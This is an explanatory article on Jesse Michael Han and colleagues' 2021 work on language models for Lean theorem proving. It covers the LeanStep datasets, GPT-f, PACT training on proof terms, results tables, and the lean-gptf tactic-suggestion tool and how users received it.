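# Jesse Michael Han's Lean Together and AITP talks on neural theorem proving

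## What did Han present, and what did the audiences already know?

In 2021 the mathematician Jesse Michael Han and several co-workers presented language models that help people write formal proofs, which are mathematical proofs in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. They presented the work at two meetings with rather different audiences. Lean Together is the annual meeting for users of Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. AITP, the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving, draws researchers who want to automate mathematical reasoning. Most of the work was joint, and Han did not give every talk.

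A language model and a proof checker complement each other because the model can suggest proofs and the checker can reject incorrect ones. The mathematics a model produces is often plausible but wrong. *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning*, a 2026 ICML tutorial, still gives this as the reason for using Lean, since errors can be buried deep in a machine-written argument and take time and expertise to find by hand. With a proof assistant checking the suggestions, a bad one wastes only a little computing time, so the model can guess many times. However, the checker cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

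### A small proof in Lean

Leonardo de Moura developed most of Lean at Microsoft Research. Mathematicians began using it in the late 2010s, and the organisers of a 2020 workshop attributed much of its appeal to an active group of users who cared more about mathematics than about software engineering (Lean community, *Lean for the Curious Mathematician 2020*, 2020). Those users maintain mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The 2021 talks concerned Lean 3.

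People usually prove things in Lean with tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step and leaves simpler goals, or none. At every point, Lean displays the tactic state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove. The slides for *LeanStep*, the January 2021 talk by Rute, Han and colleagues, illustrate this with the theorem `and_swap`, which states that "p and q" implies "q and p". In Lean's notation, ∧ means "and" and → means "implies".

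| Tactic | Effect | Tactic state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Goal: `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |
| `intro h` | Assumes "p and q" and names the assumption h | `h : p ∧ q`; goal: `q ∧ p` |
| `cases h with hp hq` | Splits h into its two halves | `hp : p`, `hq : q`; goal: `q ∧ p` |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into its two halves | `hp : p`, `hq : q`; goals: `q` and `p` |
| `exact hq` | Closes the first goal with hq | `hp : p`, `hq : q`; goal: `p` |
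| `exact hp` | Closes the last goal with hp | No goals |

Lean's error message is the first check on a wrong guess. If someone types `exact hp` one line too early, when the goal is q and hp proves p, Lean reports an error and the goal stays open.

The second check is on the proof term that the script produces. Lean stores a proof term, the complete low-level proof, for every theorem. Here the term can be `λ h, and.intro (and.right h) (and.left h)`, a function that takes a proof h of "p and q", extracts the right and left halves, and joins them in the new order. The slides print this as one half of a two-way version of the theorem. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, checks the term. Because the theorem counts as proved only once the kernel accepts the term, a tactic can work in any way, however clumsy or clever.

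The models in the talks predicted tactics. Given the text of the second state in the table, `h : p ∧ q` with goal `q ∧ p`, a model should output `cases h with hp hq`. Lean runs the tactic and produces the next state, and the software queries the model again.

### Han before the talks

Han used Lean before working on neural theorem proving. According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*, Han earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales, who co-chaired AITP's programme committee in 2021. Han's best-known result from those years is a Lean proof, written with Floris van Doorn, that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms of set theory. The hypothesis states that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that the axioms cannot disprove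 it, and Paul Cohen showed in the 1960s that they cannot prove it, but nobody had formalised the full argument before Han and van Doorn.

Han began the project in September 2018, and van Doorn joined a month later. By April 2019 they had finished Cohen's half of the proof, as Han (2019) told the Lean community's chat forum in *Flypitch*. They completed the rest that September. The whole project took a year and four days and 20,000 lines of code, according to Han and van Doorn (2020) in *A formal proof of the independence of the continuum hypothesis*, the slides that Han prepared for Lean Together 2020. In the slides, Han asked whether the work had been as easy as hoped, and answered "maybe not". The slides also recommend domain-specific automation, which is easy to write in Lean. The project involved no machine learning, but it gave Han first-hand knowledge of the work that the later models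 were meant to reduce.

### Who gave which talk

Lean Together 2021 ran online from 4 to 7 January. It was free and open to all, and the Lean community's *Lean Together 2021* (2021) invited newcomers and users of other proof assistants as well as Lean users. Jason Rute almost certainly gave the talk on LeanStep, the team's name for its datasets from mathlib and its environment for testing models, on behalf of the team. It is unclear whether Han spoke for part of it. The published schedule lists both of them, as does the title of a forum thread that Commelin (2021) opened about the talk, *LeanStep (Jason + Jesse's talk)*. But the title slide carries only Rute's name, with Han, Yuhuai Wu, Edward Ayers and Stanislas Polu on the next one. Rute (2021), in *Lean Together 2021 ML talks*, announced it as a talk by "me!". Han (2021) later called it "Jason's talk", for example in *Lean GPT-f beta*,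 where he invited Lean users to try lean-gptf, the team's software for getting tactic suggestions from a model.

The clearest case of Han speaking on this work comes from a third venue, the MATH-AI workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. MATH-AI's *Schedule* (2021) lists Han alone for a twenty-minute slot on PACT, or proof artifact co-training, a way to train a model on data taken from proof terms. Writing the evening before in *Math-AI@ICLR*, Rute (2021) also expected Han to speak. MATH-AI's *Accepted Papers* lists five authors for the paper. Rute had given a longer talk on the same subject at Harvard in March, according to a forum post, *New Technologies in Mathematics Seminar at Harvard* (Rute, 2021).

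There is less evidence of what Han presented at AITP, which was held in September 2021 in the French village of Aussois with online participation. The preliminary programme lists three items that Han co-authored but does not identify the speakers. The provisional list of participants includes Polu and Wu but not Han. It also omits other people with contributed talks, so Han's absence from it is only weak evidence that he did not take part.

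| Date | Venue | Title | Listed authors or speakers | Known speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | Lean Together | LeanStep: a dataset and environment for (interactive) neural theorem proving in Lean 3 | Rute, Han | Rute |
| 7 May 2021 | MATH-AI workshop, ICLR | Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving With Language Models | Han, Rute, Wu, Ayers, Polu | Han (as scheduled) |
| 7 September 2021 | AITP | Contrastive finetuning of generative language models for informal premise selection | Han, Tao Xu, Polu, Arvind Neelakantan, Alec Radford | Not established |
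| 8 September 2021 | AITP | LISA: Language models of ISAbelle proofs | Albert Jiang, Wenda Li, Han, Wu | Not established |
| 8 September 2021 | AITP | miniF2F: a cross-system benchmark for formal Olympiad-level mathematics | Kunhao Zheng, Han, Polu | Not established |

Han's talks at other editions are even harder to confirm. Han is the sole author of *Learning cubing heuristics for SAT from DRAT proofs*, an undated abstract, apparently written for AITP, that promises further discussion "during our talk". It describes training a neural network to help with SAT problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. One way to solve a hard SAT problem is to pick a variable, split the problem in two, and solve the halves in parallel. Han's network learned to pick the variable by training on how often each one occurred in finished proofs. On three families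 of hard combinatorial problems, its best versions cut solving time by about 18% on average compared with an established hand-written rule. So Han had already tried learning from the by-products of proofs, though without a language model or Lean. The latest works the abstract cites date from 2019, which would fit the 2020 conference, but it does not establish whether or when Han gave the talk. It is equally uncertain whether Han spoke at AITP in 2022, or on machine learning at Lean Together in any year but 2021.

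### The field in January 2021

Rute's slides showed what machine learning had achieved in other proof assistants. The percentages are the share of test theorems each system proved by itself.

| Proof assistant or library | System | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | DeepHOL | 69.1% |
| HOL4 | TacticToe | 66.4% |
| Metamath | GPT-f | 56.2% |
| Metamath | MetaGen-IL | 21.2% |
| Metamath | Holophrasm | 14.3% |
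| Mizar and first-order logic | RLCoP | 50.0% |
| Coq | Tactician | 39.3% |
| Coq | ProverBot9001 | 19.4% |
| Coq | ASTactic | 12.2% |
| Lean 3 | "Nothing Yet" | – |

Rute and colleagues warned on the same slide that the numbers are not always comparable, even between systems for the same proof assistant, so they don't reliably rank the systems. The libraries differ in difficulty, and the tests differ in their rules, such as whether a system may prove a theorem using results that came later in the library. When Rute raised this about GPT-f, Polu replied that the experiments had respected the library's order, and that dropping the restriction generally adds two or three percentage points.

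The presenters estimated in their slides that good learned systems proved 20% to 60% of theorems, about as many as "hammers", tools that pass a goal to conventional automatic provers. They also thought the field was behind the times, and their to-do list started with catching up on the previous two years of AI research.

### GPT-f for Metamath

GPT-f was the direct forerunner of the Lean work. Polu and Ilya Sutskever built it at OpenAI for Metamath, a much simpler proof system than Lean. They submitted their paper on 7 September 2020, and in the abstract, which AIhub (2020) reprinted, they suggest that automated provers are weak at producing original mathematical terms and that a language model might supply them.

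Rute explained how this works in a forum thread where Polu (2020) had announced the result of the GPT-f paper. Metamath has in effect a single tactic, which is to apply an earlier theorem and specify what to substitute for its variables. Take the goal 3 + 2 = 5 and the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal requires A to be 3 + 2 and C to be 5 but leaves B free, and most choices of B don't help prove the goal. If B is 4 + 1, two goals remain, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is Metamath's definition of 5. Earlier systems had struggled to fill in terms like B. GPT-f wrote them out as text, along with the statement of the theorem to apply.

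For each goal the software sampled several such steps. Metamath's kernel rejected any step whose substitutions did not fit the goal or whose theorem was not in the library. The remaining steps formed a tree of possible proofs, and a second learned score, which estimated how provable each goal was, guided the search through it. The best model proved 56% of the test theorems, compared with 21% for the previous best system. Training the model first on ordinary web text added 8 percentage points, which surprised Rute, who wondered how such text could help a prover. Metamath's maintainers also accepted some of GPT-f's proofs into their main library because they were shorter than the existing ones. Polu and Sutskever believed that no deep-learning system had contributed to a formal library before.

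Christian Szegedy of Google was not persuaded by this approach. He wrote in the same thread that Google's team had tried something very similar for HOL Light months earlier. The results were roughly comparable to those of its existing prover but took far more compute, so the team had turned to other problems. Rute estimated that running GPT-f's larger model over the training theorems took 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20,000. Polu accepted the figure but pointed out that it covered the proof searches that generated training data, and that training the model itself took 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours.

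Both audiences had met the idea before the 2021 talks. Polu presented GPT-f at AITP on 15 September 2020 and told Metamath's users that he thought the talk was "well received" (Polu 2020, *GPT-f AITP'20 Presentation*). Lean users could follow the forum thread, where Rute asked whether OpenAI would try Lean next and Polu answered "yes, definitely". Han asked there how much of the proof so far the model was given. Four months later, Polu, Rute and Han were all on the LeanStep team, and at Lean Together the team's talk came straight after one by Polu on the Metamath system.

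Lean posed a problem that Metamath had not, because it has many tactics, each with its own syntax, and the model had been given no grammar. After the talk Chris Hughes, a Lean user, asked whether the model really just produced a string and had "learnt" to make the string meaningful. Rute confirmed that it did. Kevin Lacker suspected that much of the model's power went into learning syntax, and proposed a search with the rules of Lean built in. Rute defended plain text because it needs far less engineering, can draw on models already trained on large amounts of text, and lets the model pick up human habits such as sensible variable names. Han answered that the model usually wrote valid Lean, and that most failures came afterwards, when Lean ran the tactic and it made no progress. Han gave no count of these failures, so the claim rests on the team's experience with the system. Han conceded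 that built-in syntax might help more if the model had to write whole proof terms instead of single tactics.

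## How was mathlib turned into training data, and what did the models prove?

A model that predicts tactics learns from examples that pair a tactic state with the tactic a person used there. Mathlib's files contain the tactics but not the states, because Lean computes the states while it runs a proof and does not store them. The LeanStep team modified Lean to record the states. It also built a second, much larger dataset from the proof terms, which Lean does store.

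### Recording tactics while mathlib compiled

Lean runs each step of a tactic proof through a function called `istep`. Rute and colleagues changed this function to print the tactic's line and column, the name of the theorem, the goals and other details of the tactic state. They also changed the code that reads a tactic's arguments to record what each argument was and where it began and ended. For `cases h with hp hq`, from the proof of `and_swap`, it recorded that `h` was the hypothesis to split and that `hp` and `hq` were names for its halves. The change had to cover every interactive tactic in Lean and mathlib, so the team wrote a Python script to find and modify them.

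The team then compiled mathlib, which runs every proof in it, and processed the output into pairs of a goal and a tactic. This produced 138,720 pairs from 18,992 theorems, or about seven per theorem. Mathlib had 42,079 theorems at the time, so more than half supplied no tactics.

The presenters pointed out that the records could also help clean up mathlib. In `simp; refl`, for example, `refl` runs on whatever goals `simp` leaves. If `simp` leaves none, `refl` never runs and can be deleted.

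They also warned that the recording code would not work as written in Lean 4, the next version. Other groups have since built tools for Lean 4. *LeanDojo* (2023) also records the earlier results that each tactic uses, and *Lean4trace* breaks compound steps into simpler ones to get more examples. In *NanoProof* (2026), Kripner and Straka credit LeanStep as the first dataset to expose the intermediate states of Lean proofs. Mathlib now has more than 255,000 proofs by their count, about six times as many as when LeanStep was built.

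### Cutting holes in proof terms

A theorem proved without tactics still has a proof term. To make training examples from a term, the team removed one piece at a time, leaving a hole. Lean can infer which hypotheses are available at the hole and what the missing piece has to prove. A tactic state contains the same information, and the removed piece is a correct way to fill the hole.

The slides apply this to `of_iff_true`, which states that if a is equivalent to true, then a holds. Its proof term is `λ {a : Prop} (h : a ↔ true), iff.mp (iff.symm h) trivial`, where ↔ means "if and only if". Here `iff.symm` reverses h, the proof of `a ↔ true`, to give `true ↔ a`. Then `iff.mp` uses the left-to-right direction to get a proof of a from `trivial`, the proof of true. The fourth hole in the table, for example, replaces `iff.symm h`, so the last part of the term becomes `iff.mp _ trivial`. The symbol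 ∀ means "for all".

| Hole | Where it is | Missing piece | Hypotheses available | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the very start | The whole term | None | `∀ {a : Prop}, (a ↔ true) → a` |
| 2 | After the term introduces `a` | `λ (h : a ↔ true), iff.mp (iff.symm h) trivial` | `a` | `(a ↔ true) → a` |
| 3 | After the term introduces `h` | `iff.mp (iff.symm h) trivial` | `a` and `h` | `a` |
| 4 | First argument of `iff.mp` | `iff.symm h` | `a` and `h` | `true ↔ a` |
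| 5 | Argument of `iff.symm` | `h` | `a` and `h` | `a ↔ true` |
| 6 | Second argument of `iff.mp` | `trivial` | `a` and `h` | `true` |

A one-line proof that uses no tactics gives six examples. In January the team presented such examples as material for extra training tasks, but it trained the models described in the talk only on tactics.

### The January results

The team trained the model on 80% of the recorded tactic steps and tested it on 3,279 theorems whose steps it had not seen in training. To prove a theorem, the software used the model to generate several candidate tactics and applied the first one that Lean could run. It then repeated this from the new state, up to a fixed depth. This greedy search never returned to an earlier state to try another tactic.

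One slide has the hypothesis a + 1 < b and the goal "a ≤ b and not b ≤ a". The candidate tactics include `split`, which separates the two halves of the goal, and `cases le_total a b`, which treats a ≤ b and b ≤ a as separate cases. If `split` is the first to succeed, the search commits to it, even if it doesn't lead to a proof.

For comparison, the team ran `tidy`, an existing Lean tactic that does the same kind of search with a fixed list of common tactics. Step accuracy in the table is the share of test steps where the model predicted the tactic used in the human proof.

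| System | Parameters | Theorems proved | Share of 3,279 | Step accuracy | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | – | 362 | 11.0% | – | 4.91 |
| Small transformer | 50 million | 386 | 11.8% | 13.8% | 3.36 |
| GPT-f | 3 billion | 811 | 24.7% | 20.1% | 3.80 |
| GPT-f, eight runs combined | 3 billion | 1,179 | 36.0% | 20.1% | 4.75 |
| GPT-f | 12 billion | 833 | 25.4% | 23.4% | 4.44 |

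The slides give 25.7% for the 12-billion-parameter model, but 833 out of 3,279 is 25.4%.

The small model barely beat `tidy`, though it proved different theorems. Together they proved 559, including 197 that `tidy` could not prove alone. GPT-f did about twice as well, but it was larger, OpenAI had already trained it on WebMath (a collection of mathematical web pages, papers and code), and it got 64 candidates per goal instead of 10.

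When GPT-f was made four times larger, it proved 22 more theorems, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. The model picks its candidates partly at random, so results vary between runs and a gain this small could be luck. Running the 3-billion-parameter model eight times added 368 theorems. This took eight times as much search, but it suggests that many failures came from an unlucky early choice that the greedy search could not undo.

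### Proofs from analysis

During the talk, the logician Jeremy Avigad asked how the model did on analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits and derivatives. Two days later, in the thread Commelin had opened, Han answered that analysis was the largest part of mathlib in the test and the one where the language models had the biggest lead over `tidy`. He posted the proofs the models had found and called many of them nontrivial.

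One of the models' proofs shows that the norm (size) of g is at most 0 exactly when g is 0. Its main step, `simpa [le_antisymm_iff, norm_nonneg] using @norm_eq_zero α _ g`, combines the facts that a norm is never negative and that it equals 0 only when g does. The proof in mathlib used distances instead.

Han pointed out that mathlib contained the lemma `norm_eq_zero` but not the string `@norm_eq_zero`, which the model had written. The @ tells Lean that the user will supply all the arguments, including those that Lean normally fills in. The model gave the right number of arguments and wrote an underscore for one that Lean could infer. It had therefore combined a known lemma with a general rule of Lean's syntax rather than copying a line from the library.

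Another proof follows the textbook argument that if one function is at most c₁ times as large as g, and another is at most c₂ times as large, then their sum is at most c₁ + c₂ times as large as g. The model used the triangle inequality, added the two bounds and factored out g.

A third proof, about adding a constant to a differentiable function, is correct but clumsy. It introduces variables in three separate steps and names one assumption `unique_diff_on_univ`, which is already the name of a mathlib theorem. Han said such repetition occurs because the model is given only the current state, not the steps that led to it.

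As a harder test, Commelin had suggested having the model prove without help that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof requires coming up with the number n! + 1, whose prime factors are all larger than n. Polu thought the model was highly unlikely to find this trick, even with a lot of search.

### Two searches

Answering Kevin Lacker's objection about syntax, Han distinguished two searches, one inside the other. The inner search writes a single tactic, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, a poster by Han, Rute and colleagues for the MATH-AI workshop, gives an example with hypothesis `h : a ∧ b` and goal `b ∧ a`. After writing `cases`, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, samples one, and repeats until it has `cases h with ha hb`. The outer search runs finished tactics in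 Lean and builds the proof from those that work.

Only the outer search had access to Lean's rules. Lacker in effect proposed adding them to the inner search too, by blocking any token that would make the tactic ungrammatical. Han agreed that this could improve the suggestions but expected little benefit, since tactic calls in mathlib have simple syntax.

Lacker then decided that "syntax" had been the wrong word. When he played chess against GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, it nearly always wrote moves in the correct notation, but some were illegal, such as advancing a pawn from a square it had already left. The equivalent in Lean is `exact hp` when `hp` does not prove the goal, which a grammar check would not catch. Rute replied that MuZero, a program that plays board games, also has to learn which moves are valid, but he acknowledged that it chooses from 64 × 64 possible moves, whereas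 GPT-f can write any string.

More recent models still make both kinds of mistake. According to *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), misused tactics were the most common error across the models it tested, followed by incorrect syntax. That fits Han's view that syntax was the lesser problem.

### Training on proof terms as well

On 28 January 2021, Han told Lean users that the team had found a way to train a "noticeably better (and smaller) model". The team published its method, PACT, in February. PACT mixes examples from proof terms with tactic examples during training.

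In the workshop paper that shares the poster's title, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) explain why tactics alone were not enough training data. People have to write tactics by hand, and an estimate from 2000 put the work of formalising mathematics at 2.5 person-years per megabyte. The resulting dataset is small, and a large model soon starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new theorems. The team's model stopped improving on held-out examples after about 1 billion tokens when trained only on tactics, but kept improving for 71 billion when proof-term data was mixed in.

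The team derived nine extra tasks from the proof terms. The table illustrates them with the fourth hole in `of_iff_true`, where the goal is `true ↔ a` and the missing term is `iff.symm h`.

| Task | The model receives | The model should produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma prediction | The tactic state | `iff.symm` | 2.5 million |
| Proof term prediction | The tactic state | `iff.symm h` | 2.9 million |
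| Skip-proof | The term with its hole | `iff.symm h` | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | The term with its hole | `true ↔ a` | 1.7 million |
| Tactic state elaboration | The tactic state | The same state with all hidden details written out | 346,000 |
| Proof term elaboration | A proof term | The same term with all hidden details written out | 1.0 million |
| Premise classification | The tactic state and an earlier result, such as `iff.symm` | Whether the missing piece uses that result | 9.3 million |
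| Local context classification | The tactic state | The hypotheses that the missing piece uses, such as `h` | 2.0 million |
| Theorem naming | The theorem's statement | `of_iff_true` | 32,000 |

That makes about 21 million examples, compared with roughly 128,000 tactic steps. The first two tasks are very close to predicting tactics, because a user could type `apply iff.symm` or `exact iff.symm h` at that point in a proof.

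For these tests the team replaced greedy search with best-first search, which kept a queue of unfinished proofs and always continued with the most promising one, so it could abandon a bad start. The model generated up to 16 tactics at a time, and the search had ten minutes per theorem. The test set contained 3,071 theorems, and each result for a model with 837 million parameters is an average over three runs.

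| Training after WebMath | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Tactics only | 32.2% |
| The first two tasks, then tactics | 39.8% |
| All nine tasks, then tactics | 44.0% |
| The first two tasks mixed with tactics | 40.0% |
| The other seven tasks mixed with tactics | 46.0% |
| All nine tasks mixed with tactics (full PACT) | 48.4% |

With the same search, `tidy`'s fixed list of tactics proved 9.9%. The seven tasks that look less like tactic prediction helped more than the two that resemble it. Han and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks keep the model from memorising the tactic data while still teaching it something useful about proofs. To test whether preventing memorisation would be enough by itself, they trained a model on tactics alone with dropout, a standard method that limits memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network. That model proved only 33.6%, so the content of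 the extra data must have mattered.

Increasing model size also helped more than it had in January. With full PACT, models of 121 million, 163 million and 837 million parameters proved 35.1%, 39.8% and 48.4% of the test theorems. Even the smallest did better than the 837-million-parameter model trained only on tactics. This fits the team's view that a shortage of data had limited the larger models.

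PACT raised the proportion of theorems proved from 32.2% to 48.4%, with the same search and test theorems used for both results. The earlier rise, from 24.7% in January to 32.2%, was not due to PACT. The tactics-only model in the new tests reached 32.2% with little more than a quarter of the parameters of January's smaller GPT-f. Best-first search probably accounts for much of that earlier rise, though the test set had also changed.

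PACT also improved tactic chaining, in which Lean users join tactics with semicolons to run several at once. The number of such chains in successful proofs rose from 266 to 425, even though the proof-term data has no semicolons.

### Testing on later theorems

The team had assigned theorems to training or testing at random, which can make a test too easy. A test theorem may appear as a lemma in the proof of a training theorem, so the model has already seen how people use it. The web data was another possible leak, since the team found the names of 595 test theorems in it, sometimes with a proof. Leaving out those theorems and 160 others whose names were too generic to search for lowered the best result by one percentage point, to 47.4%.

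Theorems written after the data was collected avoid both problems. The *PACT paper* (Han, 2021) called these "theorems from the future", and mathlib gained 2,807 of them in the five weeks before the team wrote the paper. They are also closer to what a Lean user needs, since many involve definitions the model has never seen. Later researchers test under similar conditions. *LeanDojo* has a split in which test proofs need results that no training proof uses. *Nazrin* (2026) sorts theorems so that each comes after everything it depends on, then trains on one slice and tests on the next.

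The best PACT model proved 1,043 of the new theorems, or 37%. Even that rate somewhat overstates the model's ability, because many of the new theorems were routine. The tactic `refl` alone, which proves statements that are true by definition, could prove 328 of them, or 12%, compared with 1% of the original test set. The model proved 94% of those 328. Excluding theorems that `refl` could prove, its success rate was about 30% on the new theorems and still about 48% on the original test set.

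The model's first guess was the exact name for 20% of the new theorems, but unfamiliar definitions caused trouble. For a theorem about `ordnode`, a data structure absent from the training data, the model's top eight guesses all began with `ordinal`, a similar-looking name for an unrelated concept.

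## How did lean-gptf help people write proofs, and what did they make of it?

Lean users could run a command called `gptf`, which suggested the next tactic and left the rest of the proof to them. This was a more modest task than the PACT tests, in which the model had to prove whole theorems by itself.

### One call to gptf

A user typed `gptf` at the point in a proof where a tactic would go. Lean sent the text of the tactic state to OpenAI's server, where the model produced a list of candidate tactics. Lean then ran each candidate on the goal and displayed the ones that worked, each after the words "Try this". For the goal `a = a`, where `a` is an arbitrary object, Lean displayed `refl`. The user replaced `gptf` with `refl`, which finished the proof.

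Users could set the number of predictions and the temperature, which controls how random the predictions are. For example, `gptf {n := 32, temp := 1.0}` requested 32 predictions at the default temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature gives a more predictable list.

A suggestion "worked" if Lean could run it, even if the goals it left were harder than the original or impossible to prove. When Jiang (2023), in *Code for GPT-F or other LLM used for ATP*, asked about reusing the software, Rute answered that lean-gptf only suggested tactics and, as far as he knew, did no search. So the user chose a suggestion, read the new goals, and decided whether to call `gptf` again, continue by hand or go back. The user also stated the theorem and planned the proof.

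Failed predictions, which appeared in a separate list, could also help. The model tended to propose long chains of rewrites, steps that replace an expression with an equal one. Often the first few worked and a later one failed, so a user could keep the beginning of the chain.

### What Lean users wanted

The day after the January talk, Commelin wrote that Han had shown him a proof the model had found for a lemma in a current project. He said the proof was not deep, but it was more than a `refl` proof, and he was impressed. Besides his test of whether the model could prove unaided that there are infinitely many primes, he asked whether it could finish the proof if a person supplied the number n! + 1.

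Nobody in the thread reported trying it. Polu argued that a system that needed only that one idea from a person would already make Lean much easier for many people, and he thought the team's system was "not far from it". Reid Barton suggested measuring this kind of help by trying the model on every small goal inside a proof and seeing how much shorter the proof becomes, rather than by counting the theorems the model proves. Commelin agreed that such help could come first, but still liked his own test because passing it would "turn some heads".

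Barton's measure is closer to what a user gains than the success rates that the team published, including PACT's 48%. Those rates count whole theorems, but a model that fails to prove a theorem may still save the user an hour on the routine parts. It may also prove many theorems that an experienced user could have finished in seconds.

In the same thread, Avigad asked for the names of theorems and rewrite rules, including a guess at the theorem he would need within the next three or four steps. He already knew when to use `intro` and `cases`, so suggestions of those tactics helped him little. Patrick Massot had made the same point during the talk. Polu replied that the team could set the first word of the tactic, for example `rw` for a rewrite, and let the model complete it, and he promised to work on this. That would help with the next step but not with a theorem needed several steps later,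 because the model predicted only the next tactic.

Polu, Barton and Avigad made the arguments for an assistant in the thread, while Han's posts there dealt with the analysis proofs and syntax. Han's statements about collaboration come from the beta test announcements, in which Han, on the team's behalf, asked Lean users how to improve the tool and invited them to "help us develop the future of interactive theorem proving".

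### Thirty-six commits

The lean-gptf beta opened on 18 January 2021. By then the tool had contributed to a few mathlib commits (saved sets of changes), and on 15 February Han counted 36 that listed it as a co-author. Mathlib's maintainers review changes before accepting them, so people were getting usable code from the model within weeks.

The count does not measure time saved. A commit can add a theorem or shorten a single line, and the count leaves out every suggestion that a user read and rejected. It was also small compared with the library's growth, which Rob Lewis put at about 260,000 lines over the previous year.

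Massot wanted to try the tool on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project to check a recent theorem by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen. On 29 January Han posted instructions and reported that the model had rederived one of the project's lemmas. According to the lemma, a matrix is unchanged when treated as the top-left block of a larger matrix whose other blocks are empty. Han posted the model's proof above the human one, and both are four lines long. This shows that the tool could work on a live project outside mathlib, though it saved no work here because somebody had already proved the lemma.

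### Why it was hard to use

At first the tool needed a modified version of Lean, and users had to compile mathlib on their own computers, which Lewis did. Massot called the tool a "toy" that he would definitely play with, but he waited for the official release, which came ten days later.

Problems with access and installation lasted longer. Each user needed a key from OpenAI, and Polu sent invitations in batches, apologizing for delays. In June the installer failed for Kalle Kytölä because it looked for a version of the package that did not exist. Another user got around this by downloading the package and working inside its example file. In October Ayush Agrawal spent five days getting his key to work, and concluded that his employer's firewall had probably been blocking the connection.

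The lean-gptf package was least convenient for some of its most expert potential users, the people who wrote mathlib. The package used code from mathlib, so mathlib could not depend on the package. In March 2021 Kim Morrison pointed out that this ruled out the normal installation for anyone working directly on the library. Rute (2021), in *Using gptf in mathlib development*, suggested adding the package to mathlib itself, but thought it was still changing too much, and no other tactic required users to sign up with a company. Han expected that getting the code through review would take considerable work, and passed on Mario Carneiro's idea of copying it into a separate branch of mathlib. Morrison liked the plan and hoped the command would eventually become part of the library.

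On 24 February 2022, Polu announced in the thread Han had started that OpenAI was taking the model offline. He wrote that it had been trained on a very old snapshot of mathlib and had "rotted in many ways", and he doubted that it was still useful to anyone. Mathlib had kept changing, while the model still suggested what had worked in late 2020. Polu promised a newer model and a better connection to the editor. In June, Adam Topaz asked for news, and the archived thread ends with his question.

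Users could not keep a copy of the model because it had run only on OpenAI's server. In 2023, Jiang tried to build something similar from the team's public data and an open model. His version solved about 11% of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, and most of its proofs were one line long. The result is a poor guide to what GPT-f could do, because he tried only the top suggestion at each step, but it does show how much of the system was lost with the server.

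### Later tools in the editor

Several later tools, including llmstep, Lean Copilot and LLMLean, revived the idea for Lean 4. Like `gptf`, they suggest tactics from inside a proof and check them in Lean. All of them can use a model on the user's own computer, so they can keep working when a company shuts down a server. Lean Copilot can also search for a complete proof and list library results that may be useful, which is close to what Avigad had requested.

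A small experiment gives some idea of whether such tools help. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) had seven people each translate six written proofs into Lean, three with any tools they liked and three with none. Tool access raised the probability of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50). People were an estimated 7 minutes or so slower with tools, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, too wide to show whether tools saved time.

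Most participants combined several tools, and the study did not test `gptf`. One used Lean Copilot to suggest lemmas, GitHub Copilot for repetitive code and Claude to rewrite passages in another style. Another reported that, in the sessions without tools, they most missed LeanSearch, which finds theorems from a description in ordinary language. That supports what Avigad and Massot had said in 2021 about lemma suggestions. Five of the seven wrote most of the Lean themselves. The participant who left nearly everything to AI had little experience of Lean and got only one problem right.

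Collins and colleagues ran the experiment before coding agents became popular. These are AI systems that write and test code for long stretches on their own, and they have since changed what a person needs to do.

### From Han's tools to Gauss

Han also moved from suggesting tactics to generating whole formalisations. After leaving OpenAI, Han founded Morph Labs, which in 2023 released Morph Prover, a chat assistant for Lean. According to AI Engineer, Han acknowledged that Morph Prover invented lemmas and mixed up versions of Lean. Han is now chief executive of Math, Inc., whose system Gauss translates written mathematics into Lean and completes the proofs (autoformalisation).

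Han's 2021 announcements of lean-gptf made no argument about AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. By 2025 Han was making much larger claims for formal checking. In *Infrastructure for the Singularity*, a talk for Morph Labs, Han traced the problems of alignment to "the insufficiencies of our language". Han proposed a new computational language whose statements a machine could check, and a "verified superintelligence" that would use formal verification to examine and improve its own reasoning. AI Engineer's conference summary, *The infrastructure for the singularity*, treats this as the premise of a research programme. The demonstrations in the talk showed agents starting a server and playing chess. Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn*, an unsigned company page, goes further and promises superintelligence "aligned by default". Formal checking would still depend on people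 writing a specification that captures what they want. The page lists informal requirements as a separate condition but doesn't explain how a machine would check them.

Gauss's first large result came in September 2025. In three weeks it produced about 25,000 lines of Lean for the strong prime number theorem, according to Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025). The theorem estimates how many primes there are below a given number, with a tight bound on the error. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Lean users that people had written the blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof, and had checked the critical Lean statements by hand. He said that when Gauss got stuck on a step, they broke it into smaller ones.

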